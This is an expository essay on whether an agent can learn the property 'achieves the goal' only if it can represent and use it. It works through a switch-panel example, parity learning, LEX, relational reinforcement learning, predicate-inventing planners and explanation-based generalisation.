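# Can an agent learn the abstract property "achieves the goal" only if it can represent and use it?

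## What the claim says, with a worked example

Artificial agents usually come with some way of telling success from failure. A chess program finds out who won the game; a route planner checks whether a path ends at the destination. From such a signal alone a system can learn a good deal about which actions pay off. Whether it also learns what the successes have in common, so that it could pick out a success unlike any it has met, is a separate question. One answer is that it can, but only if it is sophisticated enough to express the abstract property "achieves the goal" and to exploit it. (To exploit a representation is to choose better because of it; the word implies no misconduct.)

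Parts of this answer are close to truisms, and others are empirical claims that might well be false. The difference matters in practice because the answer makes it easy to judge particular systems too quickly, for instance by concluding that some network is too simple to represent what its training rewards.

### Agents, rewards and goal tests

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, the agent receives a number called the reward after each action and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write as ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩ in *Reward Machines*. S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions.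 The reward function r assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state, and p gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

This definition doesn't include a goal, but one can be added by giving a reward of 1 for reaching certain states and 0 everywhere else. Planners, which work out a sequence of actions before taking any, start from the goal directly. The textbook section *State Spaces* defines a planning problem by a set of states, a start state, the actions available in each state, a function that returns the next state, a criterion for acceptable solutions, and a Boolean function goal(s) that is true when state s satisfies the goal. This last function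 is a goal test, a yes-or-no check of whether a state or plan achieves the goal.

A goal test can be open, meaning the agent can read its parts, or closed, meaning the agent can only submit a state and get back true or false. In one of the textbook's examples, a player on a grid must collect four coins and finish at position (1,1). The test has five parts, one for each coin and one for the position, and it ignores how much fuel is left. A planner that can read this test can treat each coin as a separate subgoal, whereas a planner with a closed test learns only that a state failed, even if it was just one coin short.

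Reinforcement learners normally can't inspect the function that rewards them. Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason for this, since somebody has to program the reward function and could show the agent the code. They propose writing rewards as a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that changes state when certain events happen. In their running example, an agent in an office building earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without stepping on the decorations. The machine moves to a second state when the agent picks up the coffee. It then stops, giving the reward if the agent reaches the office and no reward if the agent steps on a decoration. An agent that sees only the reward has to complete the whole errand by trial and error before it gets any signal, while an agent that sees the machine can work on each of the two stages. In the experiments, agents that used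 this structure learned from less experience and reached better policies. But a programmer gave them the structure, and the claim concerns agents that have to find it themselves.

An opaque flag, as used here, is a success signal that the system can read or query without representing what the signal is based on. An abstract representation, by contrast, is an internal state that tracks what successful plans have in common and applies to new cases.

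In *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (2020), the planner is given the goal as a list of variable assignments, but it has no description of what its actions do and must query a simulator to find out. The term "black box" can therefore describe a problem in which the effects of actions are hidden but the goal is not.

### Tables and rules

One can think of a function as a table of inputs and outputs, its extension, or as the rule that computes the outputs, its intension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Lambda Calculus* (2012), illustrates this with x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1. Their tables match row for row, so as tables they are one function, but the rules differ. (Philosophers of language use "intension" for something else, roughly what a function returns in every possible world, and by that standard the two are the same. The sense at work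 in this example comes from the foundations of mathematics.)

An agent with an opaque flag receives one row of the goal test's table per query, but never the rule. It must infer any rule it ends up with, and that rule may differ from the designer's even if the two agree on every row the agent has seen.

A commenter under *On Goal-Models*, a post that treats an agent's goals as models of how it wants the world to be, makes the same distinction for goals. Preference orderings and utility functions are like the table, and a goal-model is like the program that produces it. The commenter cares about this distinction because goals can break, for example when an agent discovers that an object its goal depended on does not exist. If the goal has an internal logic, the agent can use that logic to repair it, whereas a table has no row for the new situation.

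### Ten switches and a lock

A lock is wired to ten on-off switches, and exactly one of their 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings opens the door. The agent can set the switches, try the handle and see whether the door opens, which is the opaque flag in this example. If every setting is equally likely to be the right one, an agent that never repeats a setting needs (1,024 + 1)/2 = 512.5 tries on average, and no strategy has a lower average.

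Now suppose the agent meets many such panels, each with its own target, and every target has exactly two switches on. This is a regularity in the objective, meaning a pattern among the rewarded outcomes that would let a system predict reward before receiving it. 45 settings fit the pattern, so an agent that has the rule needs (45 + 1)/2 = 23 tries on average. If the pattern is instead that an even number of switches is on, counting zero as even, then 512 settings fit and the rule brings the average down to 256.5.

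What a learner gains depends on what it carries from one panel to the next. The average number of tries comes out as follows:

| What the learner carries over | Exactly two on | Even number on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 512.5 | 512.5 |
| How often each switch was on | 34 | 512.5 |
| A complete list of past targets | 23 | 256.5 |
| The rule | 23 | 256.5 |

The learner in the second row keeps ten tallies, one for each switch, and treats the switches as independent. When targets always have two switches on, each tally settles at one in five, and the learner rates a setting with k switches on at 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ. The rating falls by a factor of four with each further switch, so the learner first tries the setting with everything off, which has never opened anything. It then tries the ten settings with one switch on before reaching the 45 with two. It wastes 11 tries and then needs 23 more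 on average, for a total of 34. This is nearly as good as the result for a learner that is right about what success consists in, even though this one is wrong about it.

The tallies don't help the learner find the even pattern. Every switch is on in exactly half of the even settings, so all ten tallies settle at one half and every setting looks equally good. Random variation in the tallies doesn't help on average either. Flipping all ten switches reverses the learner's ranking but keeps an even count even, so for every target ranked early, another is ranked equally late. Tallying pairs or triples of switches would not help, because the pattern depends on all ten switches together. For any setting of nine switches, exactly one position of the tenth makes the count even, so every combination of nine turns up equally often.

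The list-keeper, by contrast, writes down each setting that has opened a lock and tries those first. If targets come up at random, it has to open about 198 locks on average before its list contains all 45 two-switch settings (or about 3,490 before it contains all 512 even ones). From then on, it needs exactly as many tries as the learner with the rule, so further tests on ten-switch panels can't distinguish them.

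A twenty-switch panel shows the difference between a learner that has the rule "exactly two switches are on" and one that has only a list of settings. The panel has 1,048,576 possible settings, of which 190 have exactly two switches on. The learner with the rule tests only those 190 and needs 95.5 tries on average. The other learner's list has no settings for twenty switches, so it tests blindly and needs 524,288.5 tries on average.

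Such a test can mislead in two ways. First, a list-keeper might pad each of its entries with ten switches set to off. The padded entries cover 45 of the 190 new targets, so a tester who samples only a few panels could see it succeed straight away on about a quarter of them. Second, a tally-keeper that pools its ten tallies into one, "a switch is on one time in five", transfers rather well. It tries the 21 settings with at most one switch on, then the pairs, and needs 116.5 tries on average against the rule's 95.5. New cases expose memory more easily than they expose a good proxy, meaning a feature that accompanied success in training but is not what makes a try successful. A tester can detect this proxy from the order of the tries, which still begins with everything off.

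### Four grades

The learners in the example differ in how close they come to the property, and it helps to separate four grades.

The lowest level is consulting the flag. The blind tester keeps nothing from one panel to the next, so all the information about success is in the lock. This method is hard to beat when tries take little time or effort.

The next agent keeps a list of its past successes. It improves with experience and may do as well as any other agent in familiar settings, but each entry applies only to its own setting, so the list doesn't help in new ones.

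A system that predicts success from features can rate a setting before trying it, including one it has never seen. This grade includes both the tally-keeper with its proxy and the learner with the exact rule, though only the learner with the exact rule has an abstract representation of what the targets share. Katz, Wright and Bodily describe a similar difference in animals in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*. Pigeons learned to report whether the items in a sixteen-item display were the same or different, but they did it by judging how mixed the display looked. They responded "different" less often as the display became less varied. When experimenters cut the display to two items, performance fell to chance in one study, and in another the pigeons responded "same".

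The highest grade is a goal-general representation, meaning a representation of the relation "this plan achieves that goal" that works for goals not seen in training. In the example, this would mean adding a card above each panel that states the condition, such as "exactly three on" or "switches 2 and 9 match". A system trained on some cards and tested on others needs the relation between settings and cards, whereas before, one fixed property of settings was enough. When it first sees "exactly three on", it should try only the 120 settings that fit and need 60.5 tries on average. The learner that has only "exactly two on" will try its 45 candidates, and none will work.

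The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to treat a function of two arguments as a function that takes them one at a time. For example, if one leg of a right triangle is fixed at 3, the formula for the hypotenuse becomes a function of the other leg alone. In the same way, "achieves" takes a goal and a plan, and fixing the goal leaves a function that tests whether a plan achieves that goal. A system can acquire one or many of these tests without acquiring the full two-argument function. In ordinary talk, "achieves the goal" means the full function, so evidence about a single goal is weaker than it sounds.

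Taking a goal as input is not enough for a system to reach the highest grade either. Another commenter under *On Goal-Models* gives the example of decision transformers. These condition a predictive model of recorded behaviour, such as Atari games, on an outcome, such as the player eventually winning, and then sample the actions it predicts. This makes a decent agent, but one cannot necessarily query it for the probability that the goal will be reached or for whether a given plan would achieve it, and it does not reliably pick the action most likely to reach the goal.

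Psychologists have long used ladders like this one. *Levels of stimulus control* (1990) sorts animals' categorisation abilities into five steps, from simple discrimination through rote and open-ended categorisation to concepts and abstract relations. None of these steps concerns goals, so they don't match the four grades exactly, but they also move from rote storage to relations. Katz and colleagues count a rule as abstract when the animal can apply it to novel stimuli. To show this, they require that the test items be new and unlike the training items, that the experimenter not repeat them, because the animal may learn the answers during the test, and that accuracy on new items equal accuracy on old ones. Suppose an animal scores 90% on familiar items and 70% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. These scores don't show whether it applies the concept some of the time or has no concept and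 relies on resemblance. The same caution applies to a machine that does somewhat better than blind testing on a twenty-switch panel.

### Three conditions, and what would refute each

The claim is that a system can learn what makes plans succeed only if it can represent that property, has data that distinguish it from other properties, and can use it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

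The tally-keeper facing even targets has plenty of data and could act on the rule if it had it, but it has no way to state the rule. A learner's hypothesis space is the set of rules it can express and therefore learn, and the tally-keeper's does not include parity. A system that treats each setting as an indivisible label has the same problem with the two-switch pattern. The label "setting 387" doesn't describe which switches are on, so the system cannot express "two switches on". The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2010) calls such representations atomic and contrasts them with factored ones, which describe a state by its parts.

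The agent's form of representation has to suit the property, however much it can store, so "sophisticated enough" is a slightly misleading way to put this condition. A machine with two internal states, which reads the switches in turn and changes state at each one that is on, computes parity on a panel of any length. A learner with tallies for every combination of up to nine switches stores far more but cannot compute parity on a panel of ten. Finite-state machines have limits too. Reward machines, which are of this type, have the expressive power of regular expressions, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that they therefore cannot express a reward that depends on counting how many times the agent has reached a state.

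A counterexample to this condition would be a system whose hypothesis space lacks the property but which still matches the rule on new cases. For tallies and parity, the arithmetic rules out such a system. In general, the condition is true nearly by definition, but the premise that a particular learner can't represent the property has often been wrong. Katz and colleagues list baboons, capuchin monkeys, rhesus monkeys, parrots and pigeons among the animals once thought incapable of learning an abstract same/different concept that showed positive transfer in later experiments. They argue that a failed transfer test may show only that the procedure did not suit the species, or that the training set was too small. They therefore varied the size of the training set in their own work, from 8 pictures up to 128 for monkeys and 1,024 for pigeons. One failed test is weak evidence that a learner is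 too simple to represent the property.

The learner also needs data that distinguish the right rule from its rivals. On ten-switch panels, "exactly two on", "one switch in five on" and "exactly eight off" pick out the same settings, so a learner could open a million such locks without getting any evidence about which rule is right. On a twenty-switch panel, the three rules pick out different settings, numbering 190, 4,845 and 125,970 respectively. Ten-switch panels can still provide evidence against other rivals, such as "an even number on". Every target with exactly two switches on fits that rule too, so no single success contradicts it. But if an even number on were the only requirement, three targets in a row with exactly two on would have a probability of about 1 in 1,500, so the absence of other even numbers is evidence against that rule.

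A learner that had seen only ten-switch panels and then reliably went to the 190 pairs on the larger one would refute this condition as it stands. Its data would not have singled out one of the three rules, so something in the learner must have done so, such as a bias toward fixed numbers over proportions. The defensible version is that the data and the learner's biases together must single out the property. This version is weaker, and it makes prediction harder because one must also know the learner's biases.

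An agent may be unable to use a property it can represent because it lacks control or time. If it only watches while a motor steps through the settings in a fixed order, it cannot use the two-switch rule, even if it understands the rule well. Time can become a problem when a system can recognise a two-switch setting but cannot construct one directly. With ten switches, it can check all 1,024 settings internally and discard those that do not fit. With sixty, checking every setting at a billion a second would take more than 36 years, although only 1,770 fit the rule. A system that can construct those settings directly opens the lock in 885.5 tries on average.

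The use condition is the most open to challenge of the three. If the agent that can only watch learns to tell two-switch settings from the rest, on new panels as well as old, then it has learned the property without needing to be able to act on it. Trained networks can also encode properties that play no part in what they do. A defender can reply that prediction is a use too, and that a watcher trained to predict when the door will open uses the rule to do so. That reply is fair, but if anything can count as a use, nothing can refute the condition. Anyone testing it therefore has to specify in advance which choices or predictions the representation is supposed to improve.

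### The converse

The claim has the form "only capable systems have the representation". This is easy to confuse with its converse, "capable systems must have the representation", but neither follows from the other.

A system can open the ten-switch lock without the representation. A device that tries a thousand settings a second opens it in about half a second on average, without using any rule. With sixty switches, the same device would take about 18 million years on average, so anything that opens such a lock within a few hours probably carries information about where the targets lie. How far the converse holds therefore depends on the task, and several theorems about what capable agents must contain are attempts to establish when it does.

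Finding the representation in a capable system doesn't test either statement, because both allow it. A weak system that has the representation would count against "only capable systems have it". A capable system that lacks it would count against the converse, "all capable systems have it", provided the search was good enough to find the representation if it were there.

The claim also depends heavily on what "capable" means. If it means able to express and use this particular property, then "only capable systems have it" restates two of the three conditions. If it means good at a wide range of tasks, the claim is much stronger, and the two-state parity machine looks like a counterexample, because it computes the goal test for even targets on panels of any length and can do nothing else. One could reasonably object that somebody built the machine and it never learned anything, but that changes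 the question from how capable a system is to how it acquired the rule.

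## Can the learner express the property?

A programmer can build a rule into a machine, but a learner has to find it among the rules it can express. So the first thing to check about a system is whether it can express the property. This is sometimes easy to check. If two cases need different answers but the learner describes them identically, no amount of training will separate them. For instance, a learner that records only how many switches are on can't learn "switch 3 is on", because it describes a panel with only switch 3 on the same way as one with only switch 4 on.

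Even if the learner describes every case differently, it may be unable to combine its terms to express the property. A tester can check by trying to write the property by hand in those terms, for example by choosing a network's weights. If this works, the learner can express the property, though training may still fail to find it. A failed attempt doesn't show that the learner can't express the property, because the tester may have missed a way to write it. Showing that takes a proof or a complete search through the learner's rules. An AI program of the early 1980s made such a search part of its ordinary learning.

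### LEX and the odd exponents

*Learning by Experimentation* (Mitchell, Utgoff and Banerji, 1983) describes LEX, a program that solved integrals by rewriting them step by step. LEX started with a set of legal operators, such as moving a constant outside the integral, and had to learn when a legal step was also useful. A step was useful if it took an unsolved problem to a state that was solved or that further steps could solve. So LEX was learning a version of "achieves the goal", applied to single steps.

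LEX got its examples from problems it had solved. For ∫7x² dx, moving the 7 outside the integral and then applying the power rule gives 7x³/3 + c, so both steps are positive cases. Rewriting x² as x·x leads off this path, but it is only a candidate for a negative case because it might lead to another solution. According to Sleeman, Langley and Mitchell in *Learning from Solution Paths*, LEX first had its problem solver try to finish from there, with a limit based on the effort the known solution had taken, and labelled the step negative if this failed. SAGE, a program from the same period, skipped this check and treated every departure from the solution path as a mistake. LEX's labels were more reliable, but it still mislabelled a step as negative when the solution lay just past the effort limit.

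For each operator, LEX kept track of every condition that agreed with the cases so far, a set called a version space. It stored only the most specific and most general conditions in the set. Positive cases make the most specific conditions more general, and negative cases make the most general ones more specific. If no conditions remain and the labels are correct, this proves that the learner's language cannot express the concept.

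Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, worked through a case of this by hand. The concept to learn was the set of problems for which the following method works:

1. ∫cos⁷x dx
2. ∫cos⁶x cos x dx
3. ∫(cos²x)³ cos x dx
4. ∫(1 − sin²x)³ cos x dx
5. ∫(1 − u²)³ du, where u = sin x
6. ∫(1 − 3u² + 3u⁴ − u⁶) du

The last line is the integral of a polynomial, which LEX counted as solvable. The method also works for cos⁵x. It fails for cos⁶x, because splitting off one cosine leaves cos⁵x, which isn't a whole-number power of cos²x. LEX's language had terms for integers and real numbers but none for odd integers, so any description that covered both 5 and 7 also covered 6.

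Utgoff and Mitchell considered several ways to extend the language. A program can join the known successes into a new term, or it can keep the old general term and cut out the known failure. Both repairs fit the three cases, and both go wrong on new ones:

| New term | Exponent 8 | Exponent 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "5 or 7" | rejects, correctly | rejects, wrongly |
| "any integer except 6" | accepts, wrongly | accepts, correctly |
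| "odd integer" | rejects, correctly | accepts, correctly |

The program gets the third term by working back through the solution. The final state is solvable because it is a polynomial. The step before it multiplies out a power, so it yields a polynomial whenever it starts from a polynomial raised to an integer power k. The substitution step yields such an expression whenever it starts from ∫pᵏ(f(x)) f′(x) dx, where p is a polynomial and f′ is the derivative of f. At the first line, these requirements become ∫cosᶜx dx, where c is a real number and (c − 1)/2 is an integer. An exponent of 7 meets this condition because (7 − 1)/2 is 3, while 6 fails because it gives 2.5. The condition defines "odd integer", and the program can add it to the language as a new term.

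*Adjusting Bias in Concept Learning* (Utgoff, 1983) reported on an implementation of this kind of adjustment, and a later version of the system once defined a term equivalent to "odd integer" when it hit such an impasse. The process takes its name from the chapter *Shift of Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff, 1986). Bias here means anything that influences how a learner goes beyond its data, which in LEX's case was the description language.

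LEX is consistent with the condition that a learner must be able to express what it learns. Its language for stating heuristics had no term for odd exponents, but the program could build one from the integers, arithmetic and working model of each operator that it already had. This makes the condition harder to apply, because a tester has to consider everything the system can use to extend its vocabulary. Someone who had read only LEX's grammar would have wrongly concluded that it could never express odd exponents.

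The derivation also needed information about what made a state solvable and what each step did. It was an early form of what researchers later called explanation-based generalisation. With only yes-or-no labels, the program could have chosen only between the first two repairs. Even with the extra information, Utgoff and Mitchell thought the analysis was generally too difficult to rely on alone. They expected many proposed terms to be wrong, so the system would need a way to withdraw them. Placing a new term in the hierarchy was also a problem, since a program can define "odd integer" without establishing that every odd integer is an integer. This particular mistake does little harm, because the term still covers the right numbers even if it is placed beside "integer" instead of under it.

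### Which action is best, and what it is worth

Whether a learner can express what it needs also depends on what its designer asks it to learn. Dzeroski, De Raedt and Driessens (2001), in *Relational Reinforcement Learning*, combined reinforcement learning with descriptions of objects and the relations between them. The standard example is the blocks world, in which an agent moves one block at a time and can only move a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top of it. Three labelled blocks can form 13 arrangements and ten can form 58,941,091, so storing each arrangement separately becomes impractical as blocks are added. A relational learner can use conditions with variables, such as "X is clear and X is on Y", which apply to any blocks, however many there are.

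Reinforcement learners usually estimate the value of an action, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts well. Dzeroski and colleagues compared learning these values with learning only whether an action is optimal. They found that optimality transferred better to new problems, because a value also encodes the distance to the goal.

Suppose the goal is to get every block onto the table, reaching it earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. A tower of three blocks, with a on b and b on c, takes two moves, and the best first move (a to the table) has a value of 0.9. After that, putting b on the table has a value of 1, while putting b on top of a wastes a move and has a value of 0.9. The same value therefore belongs to the best move in one position and a bad move in the next. In a tower of ten, which takes nine moves, the best first move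 has a value of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. A learner that trained on small towers won't have seen that value. Yet one rule gives an optimal move in all these positions: take a clear block that is on another block and put it on the table.

Values can transfer to towers of any height if the language can count the blocks that still sit on other blocks. If m is that count, the best move is always worth 0.9ᵐ⁻¹. Values are hard to carry over only for a learner that has to store each distance as a separate case. Optimality has drawbacks too. An agent can't use it to tell which of two jobs will take longer, and somebody or something has to supply the labels. One way is to learn values first in worlds small enough for that to work, then mark the best action in each state.

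Dzeroski and colleagues also say that the relational approach lets a learner abstract from the specific goals it pursues. A rule for "put X on Y" works for any pair of blocks, whereas a learner without variables would need a new rule for each pair. This is a step toward representing goals in general, but it covers only goals of that form. Sorting the blocks by colour would require extending the language again.

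### Systems that make up their own terms

In the blocks world, the designer chose the terms "clear" and "on" in advance, and they happened to be the right ones. More recent planners try to find such terms themselves. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated robots whose states consist of continuous measurements, such as the positions of blocks. A predicate turns these measurements into a yes-or-no statement about particular objects. In the paper's block-stacking domain, the system starts with the predicates "on" and "on table", which are enough to state every goal, so it can express the goal test from the beginning. To plan efficiently, it also needs predicates for whether the robot is holding a block and whether a block is free to grasp.

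The planner first searches for an outline of abstract steps, such as "pick up block 2". It then tries to fill in the continuous details, such as the exact grasp, by sampling possibilities and checking each one in a known model of the environment. After each step, it checks whether the predicates that should now be true are true. If it can't fill in an outline, it tries the next one. Poor predicates produce outlines that look fine but can't be carried out.

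The system searches for better predicates among candidates that a grammar generates. Silver and colleagues score each set of predicates by estimating the planning time from demonstrations, because measuring it directly would require training neural networks and running the planner for every set. They use the demonstrated plan to estimate how likely each outline produced with those predicates is to succeed, then add up the expected time. The search changes the set step by step to lower this estimate.

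In the stacking domain, the system invented predicates that correspond to "holding", "not holding", "hand empty" and "nothing above". It learned from 50 to 200 demonstrations in each of four robotic environments. The resulting planners quickly solved new tasks with different numbers of objects, longer plans and larger goals than the demonstrations, and they outperformed six baselines. Predicates chosen for their effect on planning time did substantially better than those chosen for how well they predicted what would happen next.

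This complicates the simple version of the claim, because a system can express "achieves the goal" and still lack the vocabulary for what makes plans achieve it. For example, "hand empty" appears in none of the goals, but the robot can't pick anything up unless it is true. So it matters whether "can express the property" refers to the test that a finished plan must pass or to the conditions under which each step works.

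Silver's system can only invent predicates that its grammar can build, so whoever writes the grammar still limits what the system can express. Work on program-like world models has greatly widened those limits. EMPA, a game-playing agent from 2021, wrote its theories of each game in a special-purpose language that could express only rules about pairs of objects colliding, which made it hard to extend the agent beyond simple Atari-style games. TheoryCoder-2, which Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, writes its theories in Python, a general-purpose language. A large language model, GPT-4o, proposes abstract actions with their preconditions and effects. It also writes Python functions that check whether each abstract condition holds in the raw game state, and a program that predicts what each basic move does.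 When the predictions are wrong, the system sends the errors back to GPT-4o, which revises the program.

In a simple labyrinth game, TheoryCoder-2 created an action for moving onto a given position, then reused it in a maze and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These games were too easy to show much, since every system in the comparison solved them, and a language model that planned directly, without abstractions, used the fewest tokens. Ahmed and colleagues report larger advantages on harder tasks, including some that the baselines failed. The designers no longer list the abstract terms, but they still supply a description of the final goal and toy examples of what a good term looks like, such as an action "eat" that changes "not eaten" to "eaten". Without such examples, language models tend to pick abstractions that are too fine or too coarse.

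### Can't a large network express nearly anything?

If a language can express any program, checking whether it can express the property seems pointless. People often make the same objection about large neural networks, because a network with enough units can match any yes-or-no rule on a fixed number of switches.

Parity, the even-or-odd pattern from the switch panels, is a good test case. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert used it in 1969 when they discussed the limits of the perceptron, an early neural network. A single unit of the kind they studied adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. It can't compute parity for even two switches. To do so, it would need the totals for "both off" and "both on" to be on one side of the threshold and the totals for the two settings with one switch on to be on the other. This is impossible because the two pairs of totals have the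 same sum, whatever the weights.

Adding a hidden layer solves this. For ten switches, the layer can have ten units. The first fires if at least one switch is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. An output unit adds their signals with alternating signs. If three switches are on, the first three units fire and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means odd. If four are on, the output is 0, which means even. So the objection is right about panels of a fixed size, and a small network is enough.

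It is less convincing about panels of other sizes. This network has no input for an eleventh switch. A recurrent network, which reads the switches one at a time and updates an internal state, can handle any length with the two-state method. Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, combine their inputs by taking weighted averages. If a transformer gives n switches equal weight, flipping one of them moves the average by only 1/n, and later layers have to turn this small shift into the opposite answer. The shift is 0.1 with ten switches and 0.001 with a thousand. Weights that distinguish neighbouring counts on a short panel may fail to distinguish them on a long one, even if the network was always right on its training panels.

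Training is a separate obstacle, and here the size of the network doesn't help much. Suppose a panel has n switches, but only those in some hidden subset S count toward parity. Write χ_S(x) = +1 if an even number of the switches in S are on in setting x, and −1 otherwise. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Let g(x) be how much the network's output on x changes when one particular weight changes. If the error is the squared difference between output and target, the only part of the nudge that depends on S is proportional to

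E[g(x) χ_S(x)],

the average of the product over all settings. Parities over different subsets are uncorrelated with each other, and it follows that the squares of these averages, summed over all 2ⁿ subsets, add up to exactly E[g(x)²]. There is a fixed amount of signal to share among 2ⁿ possible targets. For a typical subset, the signal is about 2^(−n/2) times the size of g.

For sixty switches this is about one part in a billion. Random error in an average over m examples shrinks roughly as 1/√m, so the learner would need around 10¹⁸ examples to distinguish the signal from the noise. A different learner can solve the same problem easily, because each labelled example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and about 62 random examples are enough on average to solve for the subset exactly. So ordinary training doesn't find the rule, even though the network can express it and a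 tiny amount of data determines it.

This argument applies only to the average over all subsets, so a network whose design happens to suit a particular parity may learn that one quickly. It also assumes that the learner sees random settings and that most subsets are large. If only three of the sixty switches count, there are 34,220 candidate subsets, the typical signal can be as large as one part in 185, and the argument no longer gives a reason to expect the learner to fail.

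What the learner sees during training matters even more. Suppose the training data also include the running result after each switch. The learner can then work out, one switch at a time, whether turning it on flips the result or leaves it alone. Sixty questions with two possible answers each are much easier than one question with 2⁶⁰. A language model can use these running results if it writes out its intermediate results and has been trained on such results. A system like TheoryCoder-2 can use them too, since parity takes one line of Python and the language model doesn't have to compute it internally. An agent with only an opaque flag has the harder problem because it gets the final answer and none of the steps.

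Modern networks can usually represent the property, but that tells us little about whether they will learn it. A more useful question is whether training, with a given design and kind of feedback, would reach the rule in a realistic amount of time. As with the animals, a failure to learn is only weak evidence of inability, because the same network might succeed if it could use intermediate results or a tool.

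### When an approximation is good enough

A learner that lacks the exact concept may still have one close to it. How much this helps depends first on whether any rule the learner can express correlates with the property in the cases it meets. For parity over a whole panel with random settings, nothing short of the full rule does, which is why the tallies didn't help. This is the clearest case of a missing concept blocking learning altogether.

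Such cases are probably unusual outside puzzles and codes, because most properties that matter in practice are correlated with simpler features. Whether a learner can express a property can also depend on how the inputs are encoded. A learner that can only compare exponents with a cutoff does badly at telling odd from even, and its best rule for the numbers 1 to 10 gets only six right. If the exponent is given in binary, the last digit gives the answer. A binary count of the switches that are on would do the same for the panel. It is therefore worth checking whether a small change to the inputs would let the learner express a property before concluding that it can't.

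A partial rule's usefulness depends on the consequences of its mistakes. LEX's operators were all legal, so a heuristic that was too broad could never produce a wrong integral. With "any integer power" in place of "any odd power", the program would waste some effort on even exponents and then try something else. The robot planners have similar protection while they are planning, because the model of the environment rejects outlines that don't work. A missing predicate makes them slower, possibly so slow that they never finish in practice, but it doesn't make them accept a bad plan. An agent that acts without such a check lacks this protection, and a rule that is right nine times in ten may be useless to it if the errors can't be undone.

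## Can the system do anything with the property?

The rules of chess define a winning move exactly. A move wins if it gives checkmate or if, whatever the opponent replies, another winning move is available. In principle this definition applies to every move, but checking an opening move would require following far more lines of play than any computer could. So a system can express "leads to the goal" perfectly and still be unable to use it to choose a move. It also needs a version of the property that it can evaluate with the time and information it has.

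### From a proof to a usable rule

*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes a general method for turning an exact definition into a usable rule. The learner needs the definition, a single positive example, a domain theory (rules and facts about how the domain works) and an operationality criterion, which specifies the terms that the finished rule may use. These are normally terms that are easy to evaluate.

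In the stacking example, it is safe by definition to put x on y if y isn't fragile or if x is lighter than y. The learner sees a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 resting safely on a blue end table. The finished rule can use the features that describe the objects, such as volume and colour, and simple comparisons such as "less than", but it can't use "lighter", which the learner has to work out.

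The learner first proves that the example fits the definition. The box's volume times its density gives a weight of 0.1, and the domain theory gives end tables a default weight of 5, so the box is lighter. The proof doesn't use colour, so the learner can ignore it. The learner then works back through the proof to find out what each step required. The proof would have worked for any box weighing less than 5. The resulting rule is that x is safe on y if y is an end table and the volume of x times its density is less than 5.

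This rule covers less than the definition because it leaves out sturdy shelves, but the learner can apply it directly. A learner that only compared examples would have had to find the product of volume and density among a huge number of possible feature combinations.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that without the operationality criterion there would be nothing to learn, because the initial definition would already be a correct answer. They treat a concept as something a particular agent uses for a particular task. On that view, being able to use the property is part of having learned it, so the use condition holds by definition.

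The method also works on "achieves the goal" itself. The integration program LEX counted a step as useful if it led to a solvable problem. Checking this directly would require the search that the heuristic is supposed to shorten, so, as Mitchell and colleagues note, a heuristic containing "solvable" would slow the program down. From one solution of ∫7x² dx, the method derives a condition for moving a constant outside the integral that the program can check from the expression alone. The expression must contain an integral of the form ∫r·xˢ dx, where r and s are constants and s isn't −1.

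A system may be able to use the property without stating it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a game-playing program by Steven Minton that had a definition of a won board but no explicit definition of a position from which a player can force a win. In Go-Moku, where five in a row wins, the program worked backwards from one won game and found that a player can force a win with three in a row if there is one blank space on one side and two on the other. The idea of "leads to a win" was in its procedure for working backwards, so a search through its stored concepts would have missed it.

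All of this relies on the domain theory. A flag that turned green for the box on the table, without showing why, would give the learner an example but no proof. A faulty theory can lead the learner to a wrong conclusion. The theory gives every end table a default weight of 5, so the learner would approve putting a box of weight 4 on a flimsy table that weighs 3. If it also knew the table's volume and density, it could derive two conflicting weights for the same table.

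### When a true rule costs more than it saves

Even a rule whose terms are quick to test can slow a system down. Minton studied this in PRODIGY, a planner that used explanation-based learning to acquire control rules, which tell it which options to prefer, select or reject. The planner has to test whether each rule applies, and the test takes time even when the rule doesn't. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) state in *Acquiring effective search control rules* that the total benefit of applying the knowledge must exceed the total effort of checking whether it applies. Otherwise, learning makes the planner slower, which researchers call the utility problem.

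For a single rule, the average gain per decision is

p × s − m,

where s is the time the rule saves when it applies, p is the proportion of decisions in which it applies, and m is the time needed to check it. Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, applies in one decision out of 50, and takes 5 milliseconds to check. The average saving is 4 milliseconds, so the planner loses 1 millisecond per decision, even though the rule never gives bad advice. It would break even if it applied in one decision out of 40. If the planner could rewrite the rule so that checking took 1 millisecond, it would gain 3 milliseconds per decision.

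Savings from different rules don't simply add up. If two rules eliminate the same dead end, the second saves nothing once the first is in place, but the planner still spends time checking it. A single rule can also take a lot of computation to check, which *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* calls the expensive-rule problem. In a world with 50 objects, a rule with three variables may require the planner to try up to 50³ = 125,000 combinations to tell whether the rule applies.

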